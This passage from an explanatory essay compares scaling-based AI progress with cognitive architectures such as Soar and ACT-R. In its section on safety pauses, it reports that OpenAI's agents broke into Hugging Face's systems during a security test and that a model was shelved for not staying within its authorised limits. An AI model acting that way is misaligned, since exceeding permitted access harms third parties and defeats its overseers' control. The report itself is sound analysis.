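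The other side can cite an impressive result. The economist Noah Smith, who republished Naam's essay, notes that many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But this one result doesn't show how a smaller group would have done. Naam admits that there are few experiments to go on and that better ways of dividing up problems could change his conclusion.

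### Pauses for safety

Developers can also choose to stop. During a security test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In September it paused further work on its most capable models, and Reuters reported that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than two months later.

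Pauses this short have little effect on the trend. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, two weeks without progress leaves it about 9% lower than it would have been. A long pause by all the leading companies would matter much more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on 12 September for the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimates that Anthropic was by then improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

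### Would scaling leave something out?

Several well-known researchers think brute force in its present form lacks something that more computation won't supply.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in 2024 that text contains too little information. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun counted 2 million fibres in the two optic nerves and allowed 10 bytes a second for each:

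16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10^6 × 10 ≈ 1.2 × 10^15 bytes.

A model trained on 10^13 tokens, at 2 bytes each, receives 2 × 10^13 bytes, so the child has received more than 50 times as much. This ratio depends heavily on the data rate assumed for each fibre. In later talks, LeCun used 1 byte a second per fibre and compared the child with a model trained on 3 × 10^13 tokens of 3 bytes each. The totals are then nearly equal, at 1.2 × 10^14 bytes for the child and 9 × 10^13 for the model.

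Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Most of what the eye receives is almost the same as a moment earlier, and children who are blind from birth learn to speak and reason without any of it. The comparison still suggests that text is a poor source for some things, such as how objects move and how to handle them, which LeCun wants machines to learn from video. Models' success in mathematics is evidence against a general shortage of information, but it isn't evidence about physical skills, where LeCun's argument is strongest.

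François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. On this view, even high scores on familiar tasks are weak evidence of intelligence, because a model trained on millions of examples may do well from memory alone. He therefore designs tests that nobody can prepare for by memorising answers.

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are a serious problem for anyone who took Chollet's argument to mean that large networks can't handle novelty. Scores rose from under 1% to 62.7% in six months without a new theory of the mind. But Chollet's definition of intelligence also includes efficiency, and a score doesn't show how much training and computation it took. Developers can also train on similar games once a test is public, so each version becomes a weaker test of novelty over time. A better check would be how well systems do on a new kind of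 test the day it appears. That record is poor, since scores on ARC-AGI-3 started below 1%.

The psychologist Gary Marcus considers reliability the main problem. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written after METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, he objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar and that the chart covers only software. He also credits much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters rather than to larger networks.

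METR publishes an 80% horizon as well. For Claude Opus 4.5, it was 27 minutes, against 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50%, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. For Mythos Preview, Naam gives about 4 hours. With two points on METR's curve, one can solve for β and estimate the horizon at higher rates of success:

| Model | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
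|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 2 min | 7 seconds |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 h | 4 h | 51 min | 10 min |

The last two columns are extrapolations, and METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short. METR also used an older set of tasks for Opus 4.5. The pattern still supports Marcus about current technology, because someone who needs a job done correctly 99 times in 100 can hand over only tasks a small fraction as long as the headline figure suggests. The pattern gives less support to the idea that reliability isn't improving, because the horizons at 80% and above seem to have grown faster than the one at 50%.

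Unreliability matters less when a test can reveal the model's errors, because the model can then try again. Errors that nobody notices build up over a long job.

Richard Sutton doubts that language models are a good example of his "bitter lesson", though many people cite it in their favour. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that these models learn what people would say, whereas animals learn from the results of their own actions. He wants systems that pursue goals and keep learning from their own experience.

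Reinforcement learning addresses part of this objection, because the model learns from whether its attempts succeed. But developers choose the tasks and rewards, and the parameters normally stay fixed once customers start using the model. The model can keep notes on its mistakes, but this doesn't improve its network. None of the headline results tests whether a model could do a job better after a year of doing it. Sutton's objection therefore holds up better against the benchmarks than Chollet's, but only because they don't measure this kind of learning.

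### AI that does AI research

If the brute-force approach is missing a necessary idea, AI systems might eventually find it. Developers already use their models to build the next ones. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In informal polls that October, staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive.

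METR gave those polls little weight. It spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, looking at internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score on it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

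METR is confident that training computation didn't start growing faster, so computation growth can't explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Taken literally, this means AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the change. This can be true even if training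 computation grew steadily, since companies also spend on staff and experiments.

Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. METR saw no sign that algorithms, computation or data would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident, because it changed its mind several times as it learned more.

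A doubling of speed doesn't mean that the process can feed itself. If a new tool doubled every researcher's speed and then never improved, progress would stay twice as fast but would not keep accelerating. For a self-sustaining loop, each improvement in AI must lead to another at least as large. Suppose each gain leads to a further gain *g* times its size. An initial gain of 1 then grows to

1 + *g* + *g*² + … = 1 / (1 − *g*)

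if *g* is less than 1, and without limit if *g* is 1 or more. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In this simple version, *g* would be between 0.1 and 0.2, so the loop would add only 11% to 25% to each gain.

Naam's best evidence comes from OpenAI, where token use per researcher grew 124-fold while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose by only 60%. Experiments need chips and time, and a model that writes code faster doesn't supply either. Naam says his estimate is tentative and that forecasters have often underestimated AI. His estimate doesn't conflict with METR's, because AI could be doubling the pace at Anthropic now while the feedback loop remains too weak to cause runaway progress. The loop is getting stronger if the speed-up keeps growing, but a single year of partly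 redacted data can't show whether it does.

A METR experiment gives more direct evidence about models' ideas. Six models worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimates that each 1% gain cost roughly $2,500 in labour. Each model could spend up to $10,000. The best, Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, which would have cost about $3,750 in human labour. The contest's organiser thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable, but many weren't very original.

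Those models were older than GPT-6 Astra, and the contest was already highly optimised when they joined. But the result is consistent with METR's failure to get a single useful test design from newer models, and with Anthropic staff telling METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant. AI research may not need much originality, since much of it is trying many variations and keeping the best. If so, present systems can help a great deal with refining the brute-force approach. There is much less reason to expect them to produce a missing theory of how to learn continually or act well where nobody can score the result.

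### What experts expect

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. At the time, the best models had horizons of an hour or two. The survey's wording is also open to interpretation. Today's systems combine larger networks with much more reinforcement learning, long reasoning and elaborate harnesses, and one researcher might call this scaling while another calls it a new approach.

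Forecasts made since then still disagree widely. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The institute's demanding definition requires AI to outperform even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *METR Time Horizons*, by contrast, gave a median of about three years at the start of 2026.

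The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who extrapolates from Anthropic's figures to near-full automation of the company's research by the end of 2027. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

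The early dates are mostly forecasts of when AI will automate AI research, and the late ones are mostly for when it will do nearly every kind of desk work. A system could automate AI research years before it could do the rest, especially if AI research turns out to be unusually easy to score. People who expect both to arrive together assume that automated researchers would quickly solve the remaining problems, including present models' lack of judgement and lasting memory.

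## How a mind is built from cognitive psychology

Today's brute-force systems lack the lasting memory and judgement that people have. To build these in, researchers taking the cognitive-psychology route usually give people a task, work out the steps they follow, program those steps, and check whether the program does worse on the problems people find hard.

### From thinking aloud to a program

The Logic Theorist, a program from 1956, was an early step towards this method. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) describe giving it 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica* in the book's order. It proved 38, about half in less than a minute each and a few in 15 to 45 minutes. The program kept every theorem it proved and could use it in later proofs. It had proved one of the later theorems in about ten seconds, but it failed when the experimenters erased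 the stored theorems and gave it that theorem alone. When they added a single earlier theorem as a hint, it succeeded in 15 minutes.

People also benefit from hints and from a helpful order of problems, and Newell and colleagues took this as evidence that the program resembled human thinking. The evidence is weak, because almost any program that reuses its own results would benefit too. They admitted that they wrote the Logic Theorist to prove theorems, without fitting it to records of what people do. They believed that a practical program would have to use many human processes, since their best method of exhaustive search would have needed hundreds or thousands of years to find proofs that the Logic Theorist found in minutes. Hao Wang's program soon proved theorems without relying on human processes or exhaustive search.

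For their next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), Newell and Simon did study people closely. They asked volunteers to talk while they worked on a problem, wrote down everything they said, and inferred what each person knew and tried at each moment. Someone who mutters "I want to swap these two" has revealed a step without having to explain how their mind works, and a program that models that person should take the same step. Analyzing transcripts this way is slow, and by the early 1970s Waterman and Newell were trying to automate it.

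GPS used a strategy called means-ends analysis. It compares the current situation with the goal, picks a difference between them, and looks for an action that reduces it. *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, an online summary, includes a short run on a logic problem. The program has to turn "R and (if not P, then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R":

1. The two sides are in the wrong order, so it swaps them, which gives "(if not P, then Q) and R".
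2. The left side has "if" where the goal has "or". A rule of logic turns "if not P, then Q" into "P or Q".
3. P and Q are in the wrong order, so it swaps them and has finished.

Often the useful action isn't possible yet, and making it possible becomes a new goal. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, three discs are stacked on the leftmost of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move them all to the rightmost peg, one at a time, without putting a disc on a smaller one. The most important difference is that the large disc is on the wrong peg. It can't move until the medium disc is out of the way, and the medium disc can't move until the small one is. The small disc can move, so the program moves it first, then returns to the goals it had put aside and finishes in seven moves.

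The strategy is general, but for each new problem somebody has to specify which actions GPS can take and which differences each action reduces. Anderson (1993), a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought means-ends analysis was the main way people organise their thinking. He also argued that research on problem solving would have gone further if it had drawn on theories of learning.

### Symbols and rules

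*Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon's 1975 Turing Award lecture, turned this way of working into a claim about all intelligence. It defines a physical symbol system as a machine that combines symbols, which are physical patterns such as marks on paper, into expressions. The machine can also create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use it to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. For example, the words "buy milk" on a shopping list designate milk, and a shopper who buys it has interpreted the expression.

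Newell and Simon hypothesise that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that people could organise any large enough symbol system to have general intelligence. Newell and Simon call this an empirical hypothesis that could be false, and compare it to the doctrine that all living things consist of cells.

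The physical symbol system hypothesis gives a builder little help because it doesn't specify how the system should be organised, just as the cell doctrine doesn't specify how cells are organised in a cat. Large neural networks have also made it harder to defend the claim that symbols are necessary for intelligence, because researchers still disagree about whether anything in the networks' parameters counts as a symbol.

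Most builders on this route write the processes as production rules. Each has a condition and an action, and the condition refers to working memory, which holds the facts the system is using at the moment. The system repeats a cycle in which it matches the rules against working memory, selects one, and carries out its action. Four rules are enough to add two numbers of equal length in columns:

1. If the current column has no sum yet, recall the sum of its digits and add any carried 1.
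2. If the sum is 10 or more, write its last digit, carry 1 and move one column left.
3. If the sum is less than 10, write it and move one column left.
4. If no digits are left, write any carried 1 and stop.

To add 37 and 25, the system uses rule 1 (7 + 5 = 12), rule 2 (write 2, carry 1), rule 1 again (3 + 2 + 1 = 6), rule 3 (write 6) and rule 4. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) reports that builders of these systems agree that a person needs about 50 milliseconds for each step. The five steps would take about a quarter of a second, plus the time to recall the sums and write the digits.

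Rules can also model mistakes. If rule 2 leaves out "carry 1", the system produces 52, as some children do. Because each rule works independently, a programmer can add one without rewriting the rest. The drawback is that several rules may match at once. For example, someone who can either recall 7 + 5 or count it on their fingers has to choose. The two best-known cognitive architectures handle this choice differently.

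### Soar

John Laird, Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed Soar in the early 1980s. In Soar, all the matching rules take effect together, but they only propose actions, called operators, and compare them. The system then selects one operator, and further rules carry it out. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) gives the example of a robot that builds a tower of blocks. One rule proposes moving each uncovered block to the table, and another rejects the proposal if the block is already part of the tower.

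Soar reaches an impasse when its rules propose no operator, propose several without a way to choose, or lead to one that no rule can carry out. Resolving the impasse then becomes the new task. Soar creates a substate, a separate area of working memory, where it selects and applies operators as usual until it can make the original decision. This lets it plan without a separate planning module. A robot that can't choose between two doors can simulate going through each and compare the results. If it selects "fetch" but has no rule for fetching, it can work through smaller operators, such as finding the object, going to it and picking it up.

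Soar also learns from each impasse, through a process called chunking. Suppose a system that adds in columns doesn't know 7 + 5. It reaches an impasse, counts up five from 7 in a substate, and returns 12. Soar then traces back through the rules it used to find which facts outside the substate the answer depended on. In this case it depended on the digits, not on the column or the colour of the ink. Soar stores a new rule that if the digits are 7 and 5, the sum is 12, so the same problem no longer causes an impasse. The rule doesn't help with 7 + 6, because the reasoning didn't cover that case. *A primary analysis of the Soar architecture* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 1991) uses column subtraction as its example of Soar.

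Chunking records only what the system has already worked out. Soar can also learn by reinforcement which operators tend to lead to rewards, but it uses what it learns this way only when its other knowledge doesn't settle the choice. So a programmer can forbid a robot to hit people and let it learn by trial and error how fast to approach a cup.

Newer versions of Soar have separate memories for facts and experiences, and a system for mental images. Laird shows how they work together with a task in which you imagine the word "WOW", turn it upside down, and say when you last saw that person's sister. A Soar agent forms the image, rotates it, reads "MOM", looks up its mother's sister in its memory for facts, and searches its experiences for the latest one that includes the sister.

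### ACT-R and the memory equation

ACT-R, from Anderson's group, resembles Soar in outline, but its users mainly want to model people, while Soar's mainly want to build capable agents. Soar's working memory has no size limit, whereas ACT-R's consists of a few buffers that each hold a single item, such as the current goal or the last fact recalled. Only one rule acts at a time, and when several match, ACT-R favours those that have led to rewards. Because the buffers hold so little, the system often has to put an intermediate result into long-term memory and recall it later. This makes complicated agents harder to build, but it also means the system can make human mistakes, such as forgetting to carry the 1 in addition.

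Each fact in ACT-R's long-term memory has an activation, which estimates how likely the system is to need it. *KT Learning Lab 5*, teaching material on models of learners, gives the formula. With the usual decay rate of 0.5, it is

*A* = ln(Σ *t*ᵢ^(−0.5)),

where *t*ᵢ is the number of seconds since the system met the fact for the *i*th time. Take a fact it met 10, 100 and 1,000 seconds ago. The three terms are 0.316, 0.100 and 0.032, which add up to 0.448, and the natural logarithm of 0.448 is −0.80. The latest meeting contributes about 70% of the sum.

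Activation determines how long recall takes and how likely it is to succeed:

time = *F* · *e*^(−*A*)

probability = 1 / (1 + *e*^((τ − *A*)/*s*)).

*F* converts activation into seconds, τ is the threshold below which recall usually fails, and *s* is the amount of random noise. *Activation of Chunks and Base-Level Learning* (2020), a set of notes on the ACT-R tutorial, uses *F* = 0.4, τ = −2 and *s* = 0.5. With these settings, recalling the fact takes about 0.89 seconds and succeeds 92% of the time. If the system doesn't meet the fact again, its chances fall quickly:

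| When it tries to recall the fact | Activation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Now | −0.80 | 92% |
| One minute later | −1.47 | 74% |
| Ten minutes later | −2.27 | 37% |
| One hour later | −3.04 | 11% |

Without activation, the tutorial's model of learning pairs of items makes no mistakes after the first trial and never gets faster, unlike a person.

The equations' predicted times depend on settings that researchers adjust to fit each experiment. *Run ACT-R Simulation*, an online simulator, sets *F* to 1.0 by default, and with that value the same recall would take 2.2 seconds. The better test is therefore whether the equations predict the right pattern of times. For a fact met once, the formula implies that recall takes twice as long after four times the delay. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1999) used a curve of this kind, in which response time is a constant plus a term that grows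 as a power of the delay.

The same equations can apply to goals. GPS keeps every goal it puts aside while solving the Tower of Hanoi, but people forget some of theirs. Altmann and Trafton (2002) modelled these goals as ordinary memories that fade and need cues to bring them back, and tested the model on people's times and errors in the puzzle. Tehranchi, Oury and Ritter modelled a longer spreadsheet task with 14 different parts. Their ACT-R model fitted the first four rounds of practice well without any forgetting, but they had to change the equation to match what people retained afterwards. That is a reason for caution about using it outside short laboratory experiments. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013) also objects that no single text defines the theory and that details such as the decay rate vary between publications without explanation.

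ACT-R learns new rules by merging two that it used in succession. After recalling that 7 + 5 = 12 and then writing 2 and carrying 1, it can form a rule that does both at once for those digits. The new rule starts with a low rating, and ACT-R has to form it repeatedly before choosing it over the old ones. Soar uses a new rule immediately, and Laird reports that his group had to change this to match how slowly people learn.

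### The Common Model of Cognition

In 2017 Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere set out what Soar, ACT-R and a third architecture, Sigma, have in common. They first called this the Standard Model of the Mind and later the Common Model of Cognition. In this model, working memory connects perception and movement with two long-term memories, one for skills and one for facts. The skill memory can read and change everything in working memory, while the fact memory has access only to its own buffer. Complex thinking comes from long sequences of simple cycles, with no separate modules for planning or language. *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025) counts sixteen assumptions about how the parts work.

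Brain scans give the Common Model of Cognition some support. *Towards a Predictive Processing Implementation of the Common Model of Cognition* (2021) cites a study of 200 people doing seven tasks, in which correlations between activity in different brain areas fit the model's parts and connections. But a programmer also needs to know what rules each part uses and in what form it stores facts, which such correlations can't show.

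The Common Model doesn't supply them either. *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion* (2024) calls it "abstract, radically incomplete, and not directly executable". This is deliberate, because the model includes only what its supporters agree a humanlike mind must have, and they have not yet agreed about emotion. Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025), in *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, want to add the ability to reason about one's own thinking. The supporters' agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem, because all three architectures owe much to Newell and dozens of other architectures exist.

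### Learning concepts from a few examples

Production rules are clumsy for uncertain conclusions, such as what a new word means after hearing it once. Since the 1990s many psychologists have modelled such learning with probabilities instead. The learner has a set of hypotheses *h* and rates each one by Bayes' rule after seeing data *x*:

*P*(*h* | *x*) ∝ *P*(*x* | *h*) · *P*(*h*).

Suppose a learner has to guess which set of numbers from 1 to 100 someone has in mind, and is given 16 as a random example. The set might be the 50 even numbers or the six powers of two from 2 to 64. The probability of drawing 16 is 1/50 if the set is even numbers and 1/6 if it is powers of two, so this example raises the odds of powers of two over even numbers by a factor of 8.3. If the learner initially thought even numbers were ten times as likely, they are still slightly more likely. After 16, 8, 2 and 64,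 the odds have risen by 8.3 to the fourth power, or about 4,800, and powers of two are now about 480 times as likely. Four examples are enough because the learner started with a short list of sensible hypotheses.

In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015), Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum applied this idea to handwriting. Their method, Bayesian program learning, represents a character as a small program for drawing it. The program specifies how many strokes to make, which simple movements make up each stroke, and where each stroke starts relative to earlier ones. Running the program again with slight random variation gives a new example of the same character. The system learned from 30 alphabets which movements and arrangements are common. When it sees an unfamiliar character, it looks for the programs most likely to have drawn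 it, considering both how likely each program is in general and how well it accounts for the image.

In the main test, people and machines saw one example of a new character and had to find another example of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. People were wrong 4.5% of the time and Bayesian program learning 3.3%. The best neural network in the comparison, designed for this kind of matching, was wrong 8.0% of the time, and a more standard one 13.5%. Bayesian program learning could also draw new examples of a character. Judges who had to tell its drawings from people's were right 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

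The result shows that a well-chosen theory can replace a great deal of data, but also that relying on one has drawbacks. The researchers built the system around their knowledge that characters come from pen strokes, and it learned from recordings of pen movements, while the networks saw only finished images. Bayesian program learning is practical, unlike Levin search, because it considers only programs for drawing, but that restriction also makes it no help in recognising a dog. Its advantage was measured against the networks of 2015.

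A wider proposal is to build into machines what babies seem to know. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others argue that infants have "core knowledge" of objects, people's actions, numbers and places. For example, babies look longer when an object appears to pass through a wall, which suggests they didn't expect it. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Lake, Tenenbaum and two colleagues argue that machines should start with similar expectations about physics and other people's goals, and learn everything else on top of them.

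For physics, a programmer can supply a rough simulator like those in video games. To judge whether a stack of blocks will fall, the system runs the simulator many times with slightly different guesses about where the blocks are. If the stack falls in 80 runs out of 100, the system is 80% confident that it will fall. Such models match people's judgements about block towers fairly well. Nobody has a comparable simulator for other people's intentions. Researchers still dispute how much of this knowledge babies are born with and how much they learn in their first months.

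### What these systems have done

As theories of the mind, the architectures have done well on narrow tasks. One Soar model takes a test in which people have to find a word that goes with three others, such as "cheese" for "swiss", "cake" and "cottage". Laird reports that the model's success across the problems accounted for nearly all the variation in how hard people found them (*R*² = 0.98).

Their most widespread practical use is in teaching. Anderson's group built computer tutors, called Cognitive Tutors, that contain production rules for correct steps and for common mistakes. If a student adds 37 and 25 and writes 52, the tutor can find that the rule without the carry gives the same answer, and offer a hint about carrying. It also estimates which rules each student has mastered and uses this to choose the next problems. A large RAND Corporation trial of the algebra version in 147 American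 schools, published in 2014, found no clear benefit in the first year. In the second year, the high schools that used the course gained about 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move an average student up roughly 8 percentile points. The course included textbooks and changes in teaching as well as software, so it's unclear from the trial how much of the gain was due to the psychology.

The largest Soar system is TacAir-Soar, which simulated military pilots in the 1990s. It flew every kind of tactical mission that US aircraft flew at the time, changed plans during the flight, and talked to others in standard military language. Its more than 8,000 rules cover flying and fighting, and would not help it with an unrelated task such as teaching algebra.

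Laird's group began Rosie in 2011 in an attempt to avoid writing all of an agent's knowledge by hand. Rosie learns from a teacher who explains a task in simple English, as an earlier Soar agent did in *Flexibly Instructable Agents*. It has learned more than 60 games and puzzles, including their goals, their legal moves and what "captured" means in each. It has also learned to make deliveries and patrol rooms as a mobile robot. One explanation is often enough, whereas AlphaZero needed millions of games. But Rosie learns only the rules and basic play, starts with a large store of hand-written knowledge about language and tasks, and can't follow unrestricted English. Language models could write some of this knowledge, and *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses them to turn descriptions in ordinary language into Soar rules.

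### Where they stopped

After 40 years of work on Soar, Laird rated it on 15 abilities that a humanlike agent should have. He gave it a "yes" for eight, including acting in real time and reasoning about the past and future, and a "partial" for five, including language and learning from experience. It failed on a sense of self and on core and commonsense knowledge.

He thinks even this may be too generous, since a "yes" often means only that some Soar agents have shown the ability on some tasks. A person who can plan a holiday can also plan a meal, but a Soar agent that plans a robot's route can plan a meal only if someone supplies knowledge about food or teaches it to the agent. ACT-R models have the same limitation, because researchers usually write a new set of rules for each experiment. The architecture is general, but most of the ability to do a particular job is in the rules, which don't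 transfer well to jobs their writers didn't have in mind.

The biggest gap Laird sees is the lack of an agent that can start with modest built-in knowledge and teach itself the rest. Rosie doesn't get far without close human guidance, and it can't form new abstract concepts alone. Laird also doesn't know why Soar lacks common sense. Its builders may not have given it enough initial knowledge, in which case they could add more. Or its memories and learning methods may be unable to hold and acquire such knowledge, and then more rules won't help.

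## Why cognitive science does not yet supply the theory

Soar's lack of common sense and the new rules that ACT-R needs for each experiment may have the same cause: nobody could give their builders a full account of how people think. Many critics conclude that the cognitive-psychology route will have to wait for one. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A builder who wants to program human thinking needs a theory of the whole of cognition, specified closely enough to turn into code.
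2. Cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychology, linguistics, neuroscience, philosophy, anthropology and computer science, has no such theory.
3. The builder therefore has to wait until it does.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Intelligence*, McCarthy (1971) already called knowledge in both fields primitive and noted that people perform many tasks for which nobody had a clear idea of a mechanism.

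### The complexity brake

The best-known version of the argument comes from Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had predicted a "singularity" by about 2045, after which machines would far surpass people. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves (2011) argued that faster computers would not be enough, because writing the software would also require a deep scientific understanding of human cognition, which researchers had barely begun to acquire. They didn't expect that understanding to come quickly, because the further scientists get into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become, a problem they called the complexity brake.

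AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) lays out the argument step by step. The software could come from understanding the brain, duplicating one, or creating something equivalent from scratch, and Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045. So they were arguing against every route to human-level AI, including brute force.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, answered within days. His most interesting point, which *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes at length, concerns the size of the genome. The brain has about 10^14 connections. Identifying each connection's target among 10^11 neurons takes about 37 bits, so a full wiring list would take nearly 5 × 10^14 bytes. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, or 750 million bytes, and Kurzweil estimates that the brain's design takes only tens of millions of bytes. The genome must therefore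 specify patterns that repeat many times rather than list each connection, and experience supplies much of the rest.

This is a good reply to the claim that every circuit in the brain has its own design, but a poor one to the complexity brake, because a short design can still be very hard to find or understand. Levin search is already infeasible for a program of 100 bits, and Kurzweil puts the brain's design at hundreds of millions of bits.

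Kurzweil also compared technical progress to a gas, whose overall behaviour is predictable even though the motion of any single molecule is not. But the steady trends he cites are in the price and capacity of computers, while Allen and Greaves were writing about how fast scientists come to understand the mind. AI Impacts points out that deciding between them would require a comparable measure of progress in brain science and AI, which Allen's article doesn't offer.

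Since 2011, large networks have come much further than Allen and Greaves expected of machines built from scratch. Kurzweil hoped that methods inspired by biology would speed up AI, but most of the progress has come from more computation and better engineering. Neither result bears directly on whether psychologists are getting closer to a theory of the mind.

### Twenty questions with nature

Allen Newell, who helped write the Logic Theorist, had doubts about this long before Allen and Greaves. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (Newell, 1973), he commented on a set of conference papers by psychologists he admired. He thought every paper was excellent but couldn't see how their findings would ever fit together.

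Newell said that psychologists discover phenomena and then run experiments to settle either-or questions about them. In a few minutes he listed 59 phenomena, such as the extra time people take to deal with a negative, and 24 questions, such as whether memories fade or newer ones interfere with them. He found that the questions never got firm answers. Firm answers to 24 independent yes-or-no questions would be enough to pick out one theory from 2^24, or about 17 million.

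One of Newell's examples concerns people who hear one series of items in the left ear and another in the right at the same time. They find it easier to report everything from one ear and then everything from the other than to report the items in pairs. In the 1950s Donald Broadbent explained this by the time it takes to switch between ears, and hundreds of papers followed. In 1972 Wingfield and Byrnes proposed that items fade the longer they wait in memory, and that reporting in pairs makes some of them wait longer. Newell didn't try to judge the new explanation, but he was confident that it would not end the matter.

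He blamed this partly on the fact that one person can do the same task in several ways. A child, for example, can find 7 + 5 by recalling the answer or by counting. An experimenter who doesn't know which method people used can always reinterpret the result, and averaging over methods can produce a regularity that isn't there. Suppose that each pupil in a class learns a rule suddenly, with a 20% chance of doing so on each trial until they succeed. After one to five trials, the expected share of the class that knows the rule is 20%, 36%, 49%, 59% and 67%. The class average rises gradually even though every pupil learned suddenly.

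Newell also faulted the theories for lacking a control structure, the part of a program that determines which step comes next. Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin's influential 1968 model of memory described the memory stores precisely, but its users had to invent a separate account of control for each task.

Newell suggested building models complete enough to perform the task, studying one complex task such as chess in full, or writing one program for many tasks. He put much of his later effort into the last of these, according to Mind Hacks' *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015). He presented Soar as a unified theory of cognition and worked on it until he died in 1992. In his paper, he had chosen that same year for checking whether psychologists had found the essential structure of the mind.

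Soar and ACT-R have a control structure, and their models do perform the tasks. But researchers write new rules for each experiment, which is close to what he had criticised in the use of Atkinson and Shiffrin's model.

### Hundreds of architectures

Soar also has many rivals. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, found 195 cognitive architectures in surveys and online catalogues, and reported an estimate that about 300 exist. They studied 84 that had at least one practical application and several peer-reviewed papers, and 49 of these were still active.

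The number of architectures alone doesn't prove much, because they could share one theory, just as many makes of car share one theory of engines. The Common Model of Cognition shows that Soar, ACT-R and Sigma agree on a good deal, and Langley (2017), in *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures*, sees substantial progress over 40 years. However, Kotseruba and Tsotsos say that no general theory of cognition exists, so each architecture started from its own assumptions, which makes them hard to compare.

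The way researchers test the architectures makes comparison harder still. More than a third of the 900 or so projects in the survey simulate psychological experiments, but different groups hardly ever simulate the same one. The only exceptions are the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and a variant of it, which a handful of architectures have attempted, though they used different human data. If two groups never try to explain the same results, neither can show that the other is wrong, so few ideas get eliminated.

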